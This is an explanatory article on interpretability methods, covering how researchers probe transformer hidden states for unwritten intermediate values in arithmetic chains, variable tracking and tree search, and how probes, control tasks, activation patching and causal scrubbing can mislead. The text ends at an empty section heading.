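# Probing hidden states for intermediate values in multi-step arithmetic, variable tracking and graph search

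## Hidden states, layers and intermediate values

Language models can often solve problems with several dependent steps without writing any of them down. A correct answer alone does not show how the model reached it, because memory or a rule of thumb may produce the same output as a real calculation. In probing, researchers take the model's hidden states, the numbers it computes on the way to its answer, and try to read from them intermediate values that never appear in the text, such as a running sum, a variable's value, or the part of a path found so far.

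### Inside one forward pass

The models in these studies are transformers, the type of neural network behind ChatGPT, Claude and most other language models. A transformer treats text as a sequence of tokens, which are words, parts of words or single characters. It first turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, then runs the vectors through a stack of layers that share one design but have different learned weights. The vector at one position in the sequence after one layer is a *hidden state*. Meta's Llama 3 8B, which several of the studies use, has 32 layers, and the 70-billion-parameter version has 80.

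Each layer has two parts. *Attention* carries information from one position to another, while the *feed-forward block* (or MLP, for multi-layer perceptron) transforms the vector at each position separately. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain the arithmetic of both in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research.

Attention consists of several heads that run in parallel. At each position, a head multiplies the hidden state by three learned matrices to get shorter vectors called the query, key and value. It takes the dot product of the current position's query with the key at that position and at every earlier one. It then scales these scores and applies the softmax function, which turns them into positive weights that add up to 1. The head uses these weights to compute a weighted sum of the values, multiplies the sum by another matrix, and writes the result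 into the current position. In a line such as "j=k", a head at the position of "k" might give nearly all its weight to the place where k received its number, and so copy the number to the current position. The feed-forward block processes each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix that usually makes it several times longer, applies a simple nonlinear function to every entry, and multiplies by a second matrix to restore the original length.

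Both parts add their output to the vector that was already there. Leaving aside some rescaling, the hidden state at a given position changes from layer l − 1 to layer l as follows:

x(l) = x(l − 1) + attention(l) + feed-forward(l)

The attention term depends on the states x(l − 1) at this position and all earlier ones. The feed-forward term depends only on the state at this position after the attention term is added. The sequence x(0), x(1), x(2), ... at one position is the *residual stream*. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, described it as a communication channel that does no processing itself and carries everything one layer passes to another. What a layer writes to the stream stays there until another layer removes it, so a number computed in a middle layer may still be readable many layers later.

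After the last layer, an output matrix converts the hidden state at the final position into one score for each token in the vocabulary, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities for the next token. One run through all the layers is a *forward pass*. To produce a longer text, the model appends the chosen token and runs again. In a *chain of thought*, the model writes out intermediate steps before its answer. A model that *answers at once* does not write these steps out, so any steps the answer needs must take place in the hidden states. In their survey *Opening the Black Box*, Pan, Liang and colleagues (2026) call the two modes explicit and implicit reasoning.

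### Three problems with unwritten steps

An *intermediate value* is a result needed to solve the problem but not stated in the question or the answer. Its form differs slightly between arithmetic, programs and graphs.

Yu (2024), in *Do LLMs Really Think Step-by-step In Implicit Reasoning?*, gave models chains of assignments such as E=8, D=E-5, C=D+2, B=C+5, A=B-1 and asked for A without any working. Solving this chain one step at a time gives E=8, D=3, C=5, B=10 and A=9. The intermediate values are 3, 5 and 10, since 8 is given in the question and 9 is the answer. (The digit 5 also appears in the question, but only as an amount to add or subtract.) The *nominal step count* is the number of steps in this obvious one-at-a-time solution. It depends on a convention, since Yu counts reading off E as a step and calls this a five-step problem, although it contains only four additions and subtractions.

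Following a chain of variables involves no calculation. In *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025) trained a small transformer on 17-line programs. Every line but the last assigns a variable either a digit or the value of another variable, and the last line asks for the value of one variable. If w=j, j=k and k=2, finding the value of w takes three look-ups, from w to j, from j to k and from k to 2. The intermediate value is the 2 held by j, which no line states, although the answer itself is visible in the program. A model could also start from w and record that w leads to k. Other lines are distractors, such as b=j, which joins the same chain but doesn't affect w.

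Another example is a tree with seven nodes and the edges 4→7, 4→2, 7→1, 2→6, 1→5 and 6→3. The task is to travel from the root, node 4, to the goal, node 3. Neither of the root's two edges leads directly to the goal, so the first move depends on edges further down. Working backwards from the goal is simpler than following both branches from the root. The edge into 3 comes from 6, the edge into 6 comes from 2, and the edge into 2 comes from the root, so the first move is to node 2, and node 6 is the intermediate value. Going backwards never requires a choice, because a node has only one parent but may have several children. Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer*, used trees with 16 nodes and a shuffled list of edges, and their model had to produce each move in a single forward pass.

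### From two-hop facts to synthetic problems

Much of this work grew out of questions about facts. To complete "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", a model can first identify the singer, Stevie Wonder, and then recall his mother's name. Researchers call this a two-hop question and call the unnamed person in the middle, here Wonder, the bridge entity. Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, used the *logit lens*, which applies the model's own output matrix to a hidden state from a middle layer. They measured how strongly the hidden states at the end of the phrase describing the bridge entity favoured the first token of its name. When they changed a prompt to describe the bridge entity instead of someone else, this score rose in about 70% of cases in the later layers, where chance would give 50%. Evidence that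 the models then used the name was weaker. Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, studied which layers perform each hop. They inserted hidden states into an unrelated prompt that led the model to describe them. For "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", this method can produce John Lennon from the state at the word "Imagine" and Yoko Ono from the state at the end of the prompt. In LLaMA 2 13B, which has 40 layers, the bridge entity first became readable at layer 8 on average and the answer at layer 17, among questions that the model answered correctly. The method recovered the bridge entity in only about half of those questions.

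Facts make awkward test material, however, because a model may not need an intermediate step to complete them. Its training data may contain the whole sentence, or the words "Imagine" and "Yoko Ono" close together. Biran and colleagues discarded prompts that a model could complete from a fragment such as "The spouse of Imagine is", but this filter catches only the associations that researchers think to test. A model can also use an intermediate step and a direct association together. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues traced how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and found both a path from Dallas through Texas to Austin and a direct path from Dallas to Austin. Performance can be quite different when researchers prevent models from relying on memorized associations. In *Lessons from Studying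 Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024), models that had learned invented facts failed to combine two of them, though they could succeed when one fact was invented and the other natural.

Arithmetic chains, programs and trees avoid much of this trouble. Researchers can generate thousands of them with fresh numbers, names or edges, so that the model cannot recall the answer from its training data. The generator also records every intermediate value, which provides the correct label for each hidden state they want to decode. Researchers can also vary the number of steps and see what changes. The model can still use a *shortcut*, a rule that gives the right answer on many inputs without computing the intermediate values. In the seven-node tree, a model that always moves to the same one of the root's two children will be right half the time without tracing a path.

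### Why layers limit serial work

A *serial step* is an operation that cannot start until the result of an earlier one is available. The update formula restricts where that result can go. Attention in layer 12 reads the states output by layer 11, so it cannot read what layer 12's feed-forward block writes; attention can first read that in layer 13. Within one layer, the model can therefore fetch a value and then transform it, but it cannot use the result to fetch another value. A result also cannot move to an earlier position, because a head reads only its own position and those before it. There is no other route within a forward pass. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) states this as a formal proposition: the residual stream is the only channel between layers and positions.

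If one layer is enough for one look-up, a model can answer a query for w after the program k=2, j=k, w=j in three layers, one for each link. In layer 1, a head at the second line copies the 2 from the first line. A head at the third line can't copy the 2 from the second line until layer 2, because the second line doesn't hold it before then. In layer 3, the query position copies the 2 from the third line. By this method, a chain with more links than the model has layers would still be unfinished when the forward pass ends. The order of the lines also matters. If w=j came first and k=2 last, the 2 could never reach the line about w. The model would have to carry the name w forward along the chain, or leave all the look-ups to the positions after the last line.

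Biran and colleagues found signs of this limit in two-hop questions that models got wrong even though they could answer each hop separately. They suspected that the first hop had finished too late, when the remaining layers no longer held the knowledge needed for the second. To test this, they copied a hidden state from a later layer into an earlier layer at the same position and continued the forward pass, which in effect gave the model extra layers. For up to 66% of the questions the models had got wrong, at least one pair of layers produced the correct answer. That figure is generous because the pair could differ from question to question.

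Writing the steps down removes the restriction, because each output token is fed back in as input and the next forward pass can use every layer again. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) proved in *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* that a one-layer transformer can learn to find paths from root to goal in trees if it first writes out the path from the goal back to the root.

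A model that answers at once does not have that option, but it may need fewer serial steps than the nominal count suggests. In Yu's example, −5 and +2 make −3, and +5 and −1 make +4. Neither sum depends on E, so different positions could compute them in the same layer. The two results combine to +1, and 8 + 1 is 9. A model that worked like this would get the right answer without ever computing 3, 5 or 10. The informal argument therefore limits the length of the longest chain of dependent operations, which is also what formal bounds on depth concern. The layout of the problem does not determine that length.

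### Four questions about a hidden value

Researchers test whether hidden states contain an intermediate value with the logit lens or with a *probe*, a small classifier trained to predict the value from hidden states. If the method doesn't find the value, the result is hard to interpret, because the model may have computed the answer without that value or may represent it in a form that the method cannot detect.

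A value can be readable from a hidden state without affecting the output. To test whether the model uses the value, researchers change it and check whether the answer changes to match. Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the activity that represented Texas in the Dallas prompt and switched on the activity for California, which they had identified in a similar prompt about Oakland. Claude 3.5 Haiku then answered "Sacramento".

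If the layer-by-layer picture is right, each value should become readable before the next. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, saw this order in an eight-layer transformer they trained from scratch on made-up facts. Evidence of the bridge entity was strong by layer 5, and evidence for the answer grew after that. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-Order Inversion*, found the reverse in Llama 3 8B on real four-hop questions. The final answer became readable at layer 4.2 on average, and the first bridge entity at layer 5.6. The gap is small and readings from such early layers are noisy, but the order remained after Liu and colleagues applied their filters. They attribute it to a broad recall of related facts, which would not have to follow the order of the hops.

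The number of hops that models can manage in one forward pass has been rising. In a test by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, Gemini 3 Pro correctly answered 60% of two-hop and 34% of three-hop factual questions without any chain of thought, compared with 31% and 7% for Claude Opus 4. These scores are based on the number of hops in the question, and a model may have carried out fewer serial steps to reach its answer.

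## Training a probe and checking what its result means

To find out whether a model has computed a running sum, researchers run it on a large set of problems whose running sums they already know. Yu did this with 2,000 chains of assignments like the one that begins with E=8 and ends with A=B-1. For each chain, Yu saved the hidden states of Qwen2.5-72B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, at the last token of the prompt, where the model is about to give its answer. Each saved state h received a label, for instance the value of C in that chain, and Yu fitted a classifier to predict the label from the state:

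predicted value = argmax(Wh + b)

Yu kept all values between 0 and 19, so W is a matrix with 20 rows and b is a list of 20 constants. Multiplying row i by h and adding the i-th constant gives a score for the value i, and argmax picks the value with the highest score. During training, softmax turns the scores into probabilities, and an optimiser repeatedly adjusts W and b, but not the language model's weights, to raise the probability of the correct label.

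A hidden state in this model has 8,192 entries, so W contains more than 160,000 weights. With that many weights, a classifier can fit 1,600 training examples even if their labels are random, so only its accuracy on new problems is informative. Yu tested on the remaining 400. Yu averaged the 80 layers in pairs, which left 40 sets of states, and trained a separate classifier for each value and set, or 200 classifiers for a five-step problem. Plotting test accuracy against layer gives one curve per value. If the curve for C rose from 5%, which is chance, to 90% at layer 30, a linear classifier could recover C from that layer's states.

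Studies that probe several positions need many more classifiers. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) fits a separate classifier for each combination of training checkpoint, digit column, layer, token type and target. The targets are the incoming carry, the outgoing carry and the result digit in column addition. *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026) trains probes for the inputs as well as the intermediate states, which helps show whether a hidden state holds a result or only the numbers used to compute it.

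A probe must be tested on problems that were not used to train it, even in part. *Register Tokens for Bounded-State Reasoning in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) takes several states from each arithmetic expression and puts them all in either the training set or the test set. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) likewise kept all states from one question together in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*. Their probes predicted whether copying a state into another run would produce the right answer, which happened for only 17% of states in Llama 3.1 8B. A probe that always predicted failure would be 83% accurate, so they reported how often a probe ranks a successful state above an unsuccessful one. This averaged 84%, compared with 50% for guessing.

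### The assumed number code

Yu's classifier has a separate row of weights for each value. Other probes rely on stronger assumptions about how the model represents numbers, and they can miss a value that is present if those assumptions are wrong. In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025) compared four kinds of probe on Google's 26-layer Gemma 2 2B. They gave the model 800 three-digit additions, such as 327+471, and saved its hidden state at the equals sign. They used 70% of the additions to train the probes to predict the hundreds digit that the model was about to write. In a harder test, they trained the probes on additions of three- to five-digit numbers and applied them to word problems that the model solved step by step in its own words.

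| Probe | Predicted digit | Weights | Additions, last layers | Word problems, best layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar linear | w·h + b, rounded | 2,304 | low in every layer | 3% |
| Multi-class linear | the i with the highest wᵢ·h | 23,040 | about 92% | 87% |
| Small nonlinear (MLP) | the i with the highest score after a hidden layer of 512 units | about 1.2 million | about 92% | 85% |
| Circular | angle of the point (w₁·h, w₂·h), times 10/2π | 4,608 | about 92% | 66% |

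The scalar probe fails because it requires a direction along which the digits run in order from 0 to 9. When Sun and colleagues plotted the main directions of variation in layer 25, the digits lay roughly in a circle. Suppose they are evenly spaced, with 0 at 0°, 1 at 36° and so on up to 9 at 324°. Along the horizontal axis, 1 and 9 both have the coordinate cos 36° = 0.81, and 2 and 8 both have 0.31. Tilting the axis doesn't help, because the coordinate along any axis rises over half the circle and falls over the other half. The multi-class probe avoids this problem because it has separate weights for each digit. If each digit's weights point towards its place on the circle, the correct digit scores 1 and its nearest neighbours score 0.81.

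Researchers call both of these linear probes, so readers need to check the probe's formula when a paper reports that a linear probe found nothing. Sun and colleagues got similar results with Phi-3, where all the probes except the scalar one exceeded 90% in the final layers. The circular probe does well on bare additions with a fifth as many weights as the multi-class probe, which supports the idea of a circular code. Its larger drop on word problems suggests that a circle describes the code less completely there.

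The logit lens relies on a stronger assumption than a probe does, namely that a middle layer already represents the value in the format the last layer uses for output tokens. The lens has no weights to train, so it can't learn to do the arithmetic itself, and finding the value with it is more convincing than finding it with a probe. Failing to find the value is less informative, because the layer may represent it in a different format. Gemma also splits numbers into single digits, so the lens can score candidates for one digit but not for a number such as 14, which has no token.

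### Accuracy without a computed value

A probe can beat blind guessing even when the model has computed nothing, because the visible numbers restrict the hidden ones. Yu drew each value in a chain independently and uniformly from 0 to 19, and the amount added at each step was the difference between neighbouring values. If a line reads D=E+15, D must lie between 15 and 19, so a guess is right one time in five instead of one in twenty.

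In general, an addend d leaves 20 − |d| possible results, all equally likely. The chance of drawing that addend is (20 − |d|)/400, because 20 − |d| of the 400 possible pairs of neighbouring values differ by d. A probe that sees only the addend and guesses as well as possible is right with probability

Σ (20 − |d|)/400 × 1/(20 − |d|) = 39/400 = 9.75%

where the sum runs over the 39 addends from −19 to 19. The two factors cancel, and each addend contributes 1/400. Blind guessing would score 5%.

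The leak grows if the state contains more of the addends. Knowing k addends in a row fixes k + 1 neighbouring values except for a common shift up or down. Every such pattern has exactly one version whose smallest value is 0, so there are 20^(k+1) − 19^(k+1) patterns among 20^(k+1) equally likely chains. The best possible accuracy is the number of patterns divided by the number of chains, or 1 − 0.95^(k+1). This gives 9.75% for one addend, 14.3% for two and 22.6% for all four in a five-step chain, even if the state doesn't contain the starting value. An accuracy of 20% for a middle value, four times the rate of blind guessing, would therefore not be evidence that the model had computed a running sum.

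Hidden states carry traces of the input. Shalev Merin (2026), in *Copied, Mixed or Computed?*, changed single tokens in word problems and looked for the effect at the last token of the prompt. Every token tested left a readable trace there, including a number in an irrelevant sentence and the colour of some park benches. To measure how much these traces help a probe, Shalev Merin proposes training the same probe on the visible operands instead of hidden states, and crediting the model only with accuracy above that baseline, the "copy ceiling". *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* excludes tokens that already contain the digit the probe has to predict, since these would leak the answer more directly.

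If the state also holds the starting value, the probe may be able to do the whole calculation itself. A nonlinear probe can learn to add, and so can a multi-class linear probe. Suppose a hidden state represents two operands, x and y, as magnitudes along two directions. A linear probe can then give each candidate i the score 2i(x + y) − i², which is always highest at i = x + y. For 3 + 4, the candidates 6, 7 and 8 score 48, 49 and 48. Perfect accuracy from this probe would show only that the hidden state encodes both operands.

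Sun and colleagues faced this problem when their probes recovered the correct digit with over 90% accuracy on a set that included many additions the model had got wrong. They checked whether the probes were doing the addition themselves. At layer 5, nonlinear probes could already recover the operands' digits with 88% to 100% accuracy, but no probe predicted the sum well until much later layers. This counts against that explanation, although later layers might rearrange the operands into a form that is easier to add. They cautiously concluded that the states contain partial and noisy information about the correct result, which the probes learn to refine.

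A probe may find a value that the model has computed at a position where that value doesn't affect the answer. Shalev Merin gave Qwen2.5-7B prompts asking for the capital of the country that contains a given city. From layer 12 on, a simple classifier could identify the country, which the prompt didn't name, from the hidden state at the last token with 92% to 100% accuracy. Replacing that entire hidden state with one from a prompt about another country had no effect on the answer when done at layers up to 20. Making the same replacement at the city's name, in layers 4 to 12, switched the answer to the other country's capital in 82% to 84% of prompts. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) reports a similar result in models trained on nested brackets. Probes could still read nesting depth on unfamiliar kinds of input, but removing the directions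 that encoded it barely changed the models' behaviour.

### Values that a probe misses

A probe can also fail on a value that is certainly present. Shalev Merin took 77 word problems and made sets of ten copies that differed only in the last digit of one number. Any difference between their later hidden states must come from that digit. With the average state of each set subtracted, a probe identified the digit from the hidden state at the last token with an average accuracy between 79% and 88% in three models, and between 92% and 97% in a fourth. An ordinary probe, which is given one prompt at a time, scored 12% to 27%, where guessing gives 10%. Training on about 45,000 questions raised this to 52% at best.

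The digit is hard to read because it changes the state much less than the rest of the question does. In one of the models, the spread of states within a set of ten was 5% to 7% of the spread between questions. Chains with a fixed format are much easier to read. When prompts were bare additions that differed only in their numbers, the ordinary probe recovered both operands with 96% to 100% accuracy. A failed probe is therefore weaker evidence that a value is absent on word problems than on problems like Yu's. However, Shalev Merin tested copied digits, and computed values may be easier or harder to read.

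The value may also be at a position that the researchers did not probe. Brinkmann and colleagues trained probes to recover edges from the hidden states of their tree-searching transformer. In the prompt, each edge is a pair of tokens, the parent node followed by the child. After the first layer, probes recovered the edge perfectly at the child's token but scored only 0.19 on a scale from 0 to 1 at the parent's, because the parent's token comes first and cannot receive information from the child's. Shalev Merin found that, in one model, an ordinary probe could read even a copied digit perfectly at the digit's own token but did no better than guessing three tokens later. A study that probes only the last token, as Yu's does, can miss a running sum that the model keeps at the line where it is computed.

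Probing every position solves this, but with so many probes, some can score well by chance. Probing for five values at 80 layers and 40 positions requires 16,000 probes. If each probe guessed independently among 20 options on 400 test problems, the best would score nearly 10%. Researchers who search this widely need to choose the best position on one set of problems and measure its accuracy on another.

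### Control labels and unseen operands

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduced the standard check on what a probe has learned by itself. Hewitt and Liang trained probes to predict a word's part of speech from the hidden states of ELMo, a language model from before transformers were widely used. For comparison, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech and used that label wherever the word appeared. A probe can learn these random labels only by memorising the label for each word. They defined a probe's *selectivity* as its accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on the random ones.

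A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real labels and 71.2% on the random ones, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A nonlinear probe scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5 points, so its slightly higher accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo. Cutting its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised selectivity to 16.6 points and barely reduced accuracy. Layers can also rank differently by selectivity than by accuracy. With a linear probe, ELMo's first layer gave slightly higher accuracy than its second, 97.2% against 96.6%, but its selectivity was 5.4 points lower, perhaps because the words themselves are easier to identify in the first layer. A curve of accuracy against depth can mislead in the same way.

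The method needs some adapting for arithmetic because it works only if the test items also appeared in training. A researcher could assign a fixed random label to each addend or each pair of operands. *Register Tokens for Bounded-State Reasoning in Diffusion Language Models* instead shuffles the training labels across problems and averages the results of 20 shuffles. None of its test expressions appear in training, so memorising the shuffled labels can't help a probe in the test. Probes trained on these labels will score near chance even if they are capable of learning addition. The control can therefore reveal an uneven distribution of labels or a faulty split, but it can't detect whether a probe is doing the arithmetic itself.

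When operands leak, high selectivity does not establish that the representation encodes the property, although Barez and colleagues treat it as a sign of this. The 9.75% in Yu's setup comes from a real relation between addends and results, which random labels destroy, so the leak counts in full towards selectivity. Low selectivity can be misleading too. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that a high score on random labels must come from the probe alone. Its own probe scored 74.48% on random labels, which would make it the least selective of those compared, although another test had pointed the other way.

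Researchers can test for memorised sums more directly by holding out combinations of operands, for example by removing every problem containing 3 + 4 from the training set while keeping 3 and 4 in other pairs. A probe that had only stored the answer to each pair would then fail on 3 + 4, but one using the rule 2i(x + y) − i² would still succeed. The copy ceiling has a related weakness, since by the same rule a probe given only the operands could reach 100% on plain sums. Shalev Merin avoids this by probing for remainders, such as (a + b) mod 5, which no linear probe can get right for every pair of operands when it sees each operand separately. Accuracy above the ceiling then shows that the model has combined the operands, though not necessarily by adding them. Shalev Merin also checks whether the state favours a + b in addition problems and a − b in otherwise identical subtraction problems.

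### Replacing a hidden state

None of these checks shows that the model uses the value. *Activation patching* tests this by copying a hidden state from one run into another. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, start with a clean input x and a corrupted input x′ that leads to a different answer. Let y be the model's answer to the clean input and y′ its answer to the corrupted one. The *logit difference* measures how strongly the model favours the clean answer in a given run:

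LD = log p(y) − log p(y′)

They then run the model on the corrupted input with one or more hidden states replaced by those from the clean run, and calculate the normalised logit difference:

NLD = (LD patched − LD corrupted) / (LD clean − LD corrupted)

An NLD of 0 means the patch had no effect, and an NLD of 1 means it fully restored the clean preference. In Yu's chain, changing E=8 to E=6 changes the answer from 9 to 7. Suppose the logit difference is 4 in the clean run and −4 in the corrupted run. If patching the state at the end of one line raises the corrupted run's difference to 2, the NLD is (2 + 4)/(4 + 4) = 0.75, so something in that state affects the answer.

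Patching the whole state does not show which information in it affects the output, because the patch also carries over any copies of the input. Shalev Merin demonstrated this on two-step problems in which b is the sum or difference of two digits and the answer also depends on b. Qwen2.5-7B had to write b and then the answer. Replacing the state at the end of b's equation with one from another problem made the model write the other problem's b in 96% of cases, but nearly all of this effect came from a copy of one operand, the digit at that position. Replacing only the directions that encode that digit worked just as often, while replacing the directions for b without their overlap with the copied digit worked in only 2% of cases.

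A patch that has no effect is also ambiguous. Other positions may hold the same information, or the model may encode the value in directions that the patch didn't replace. Shalev Merin recommends interpreting such a result only alongside a patch that does have an effect, on a value of similar strength and at a similar distance from the answer. Li and colleagues reduce the risk of missing information held at other positions by replacing all positions up to a chosen point at once. They also predict different patching and probing patterns for several possible algorithms.

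*Causal scrubbing* tests a more specific claim about what a state represents. The method comes from Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing*, published in 2022. Researchers first state a hypothesis, for example that a certain hidden state matters only because it holds C=5. They then replace it with the state from a randomly chosen problem where C is also 5 but the other numbers differ. If the hypothesis is right, the answer should stay the same. The full procedure works back from the output to the input, making every replacement that the hypothesis permits, and also swaps in random states wherever the hypothesis says that a part of the model is irrelevant. Brinkmann and colleagues express the result as the share of performance that survives:

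recovered loss = (L scrubbed − L random) / (L model − L random)

L is the average loss, where the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct answer. L model is the loss of the intact model, and L scrubbed is its loss after the replacements. L random is the loss from guessing uniformly, which for 20 values is ln 20, or about 3.0. If the intact model has a loss of 0.1 and the scrubbed model 0.5, the hypothesis recovers (0.5 − 3.0)/(0.1 − 3.0), or 86%. Redwood Research instead sets the zero point at the model's loss after randomly permuting the correct answers. A confident model has a much higher loss on permuted answers than uniform guessing does, so the same scrubbed loss gives a higher percentage. If the loss on permuted answers were 10, the hypothesis would recover 96%.

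Causal scrubbing can sometimes distinguish which partial sums a system computes. *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* applied it to a small hand-built program that adds four digits in a fixed order, and tested all 24 orders as hypotheses. Swapping the first two digits didn't change the loss, since their sum is the same either way, but other changes to the order raised it. The method can't distinguish two ways of computing the same function within a single step, or two quantities that always vary together in the data.

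Causal scrubbing can also accept a false hypothesis. *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* gives another example, in which a program adds a list of numbers but always gives a total that is 2 too high. The last number is either −1 or 1, and the false hypothesis is that the program ignores it. Replacing that number at random makes the error 0 in a quarter of cases, 4 in another quarter and 2 in the rest. The average error is still 2, so the hypothesis appears to recover all of the program's performance. Checking the loss on individual problems shows that the hypothesis is false. Such cancellation is more likely when a model often gets the task wrong, as language models do on longer chains when they answer immediately.

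## Looking for running sums in language models that answer at once

### A prompted model and a trained model

Yu compared two models on chains of three, four and five steps. One was Qwen2.5-72B, which Yu prompted to reply with only the value of A. Yu used this larger model after finding that ordinary models of about 7 billion parameters could hardly solve such chains without written steps. The other was a version of Mistral-7B that earlier researchers had trained on school word problems, gradually removing the written steps from the training examples until the model gave only the answer. Yu probed both models only at the last token of the prompt.

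In Qwen, the probes recovered the starting value and the final answer from the later layers. They mostly failed on the values in between, especially in longer chains. The answer abruptly became readable in the last layers, without the previous value becoming readable first. Yu speculated that the model guesses the answer from experience instead of working through the steps.

In Mistral, by contrast, the values became readable in the order of the chain, and each value's curve began to rise only after the previous one had risen. In five-step chains, the model ran out of layers before it reached the last two values, and it answered 4.8% of these chains correctly, about the 5% expected from guessing among 20 values. A simple step-by-step procedure doesn't explain why the second value's curve began to rise at layer 20 in three-step chains but at layer 23 in four-step chains, since computing that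 value takes the same two numbers in both.

Yu then changed the format of the problems without making the arithmetic harder. One version reversed the lines, so that A=B-1 came first and E=8 last. The other divided every number by ten. When Yu let Qwen2.5 models write out their steps, even the one with 1.5 billion parameters scored nearly 100% in every format. Without written steps, accuracy usually fell:

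| Format | Mistral, 3 steps | Mistral, 4 steps | Mistral, 5 steps | Qwen, 3 steps | Qwen, 4 steps | Qwen, 5 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 78.2% | 31.9% | 4.8% | 99.8% | 83.2% | 65.2% |
| Reversed | 13.7% | 4.7% | 1.8% | 89.0% | 41.9% | 14.9% |
| Divided by ten | 10.0% | 15.2% | 5.4% | 90.1% | 80.5% | 59.1% |

The reversed chains cast some doubt on Yu's explanation for Qwen. At the last token the model can attend to every line in any order, so a model that added up all the numbers there should cope with reversed lines. Reversal would be a problem for a model that worked out each value at its own line, because D=E-5 now comes before E=8, so D cannot be computed at its line. Qwen's fall from 65.2% to 14.9% on five-step chains is what we would expect if it kept running values at the lines, where Yu did not probe. But the fall may also have happened because reversed chains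 are less familiar to the model. Reversing the lines also made every value except the first unreadable in Mistral, which suggests that its orderly curves depended on the layout too.

Probing a single position is therefore the main weakness of the study. The samples were also small. With 400 test chains, an accuracy of 20% has a margin of error of about 4 points, and a probe trained on more chains might have found fainter signals. To save computing resources, Yu stored Qwen's weights with only 4 bits each and averaged its hidden states over pairs of layers. The 4-bit weights add rounding errors to the hidden states. The averaging probably did little harm, because each layer adds to the residual stream, so a value written by the second layer of a pair appears at half strength in that pair's average and at full strength in the next. Qwen and Mistral are also hard to compare, because they differ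 in size, number of layers and prompt format as well as in training.

In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) studied another model trained to drop its written steps, this one for multi-digit multiplication, and found that it does store partial results. It uses attention to store the products of pairs of digits and retrieve them when needed. They also got a model to learn the task by adding a second training objective, to make the running sum predictable by a linear probe. The running sum is clearly useful for this task, but this result is little evidence about whether ordinary language models form running sums without such training.

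### Probing at the plus signs

Chen, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *States Hidden in Hidden States*, looked for each running sum at the first position where the model could have computed it. They used plain sums such as 13+24+41= and probed only the hidden states at the plus signs and the equals sign. If the model adds as it reads, the state at the second plus sign should contain 37. Most of their analysis is of Qwen-72B, an earlier model from the same family as Yu's.

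In their easier test, the sum at each position could take only ten values, so guessing would score 10%. The best accuracies were as follows:

| Position | Numbers to add | First ten layers | Later layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second plus sign | 2 | 92% | 100% |
| Third plus sign | 3 | 92% | 99% |
| Fourth plus sign | 4 | 92% | 74% |
| Fifth plus sign | 5 | 87% | 62% |
| Equals sign | 6 | 75% | 37% |

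In a harder test, where the probes had to pick the exact sum from hundreds of possibilities, accuracy in the later layers fell sharply after the second plus sign. Chen and colleagues conclude that the model keeps a running sum but loses precision as it passes the sum along.

They think the early and later layers do different jobs. When they put the instruction "Ignore the following formula and answer with apple" before a sum, the best accuracy in the first ten layers stayed the same, but accuracy in the later layers dropped considerably. They infer that the early layers add up any numbers in the prompt, and that the later layers redo the calculation based on the task.

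The probes had a hidden layer, so they could themselves have learned to add operands that the model had only copied to the plus sign. Chen and colleagues did not compare them with probes trained on the operands. They repeated the test on formulas that contained a subtraction and got similar results, but a probe trained on subtractions can learn to subtract. The "apple" result is better evidence that the later layers hold something related to the task, although the model may also have stopped copying the operands once they became irrelevant.

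A model could also produce a readable total without a series of additions. Suppose an attention head gives equal weight to all six numbers, and the vectors it copies represent each number's size along one direction. Its output along that direction is then their average, which is the total divided by six. One head in one layer could produce this without forming a partial sum. Chen and colleagues did not test this possibility, but it might help explain why the early layers do almost as well with five numbers as with two.

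To find out whether the model uses what it stores at the plus signs, the researchers blocked all tokens after the first plus sign from attending to the first number. Any information about that number then had to pass through the plus sign. Qwen-72B still solved some sums of one-digit numbers, though clearly fewer than before. This shows that the model can fetch information from a plus sign. But only one number comes before the first plus sign, so the experiment did not test whether the model uses a running sum.

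Another experiment examined the order of the additions in a+b+c+d. Probe accuracy peaked first for c+d, several layers later for b+c+d, and last for the full total. Chen and colleagues take this to rule out a method that adds a+b and c+d separately and then combines them. The result does not establish this, because a probe may be able to assemble b+c+d from parts that the model never combined. The order is also the reverse of what the running-sum account predicts, since a model that adds as it reads would compute a+b first and would not need b+c+d.

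Chen and colleagues could have found running sums where Yu did not for several reasons. They probed the positions where such sums would first be available, while Yu looked only at the end of the prompt. In the later layers, Chen and colleagues' own probes were least accurate at the equals sign, which ended their prompts. They also had a much larger set of problems (131,300), and their plain sums did not require the model to match variable names across lines. Finally, Yu used linear probes, which could have missed a value that only a nonlinear probe can read. When Chen and colleagues tried a linear probe, its accuracy fell to almost zero between layers 50 and 65, after which the accuracy of their nonlinear probes rose sharply. However, their nonlinear probes could have found sums that the model had not computed.

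### Before and after the first written step

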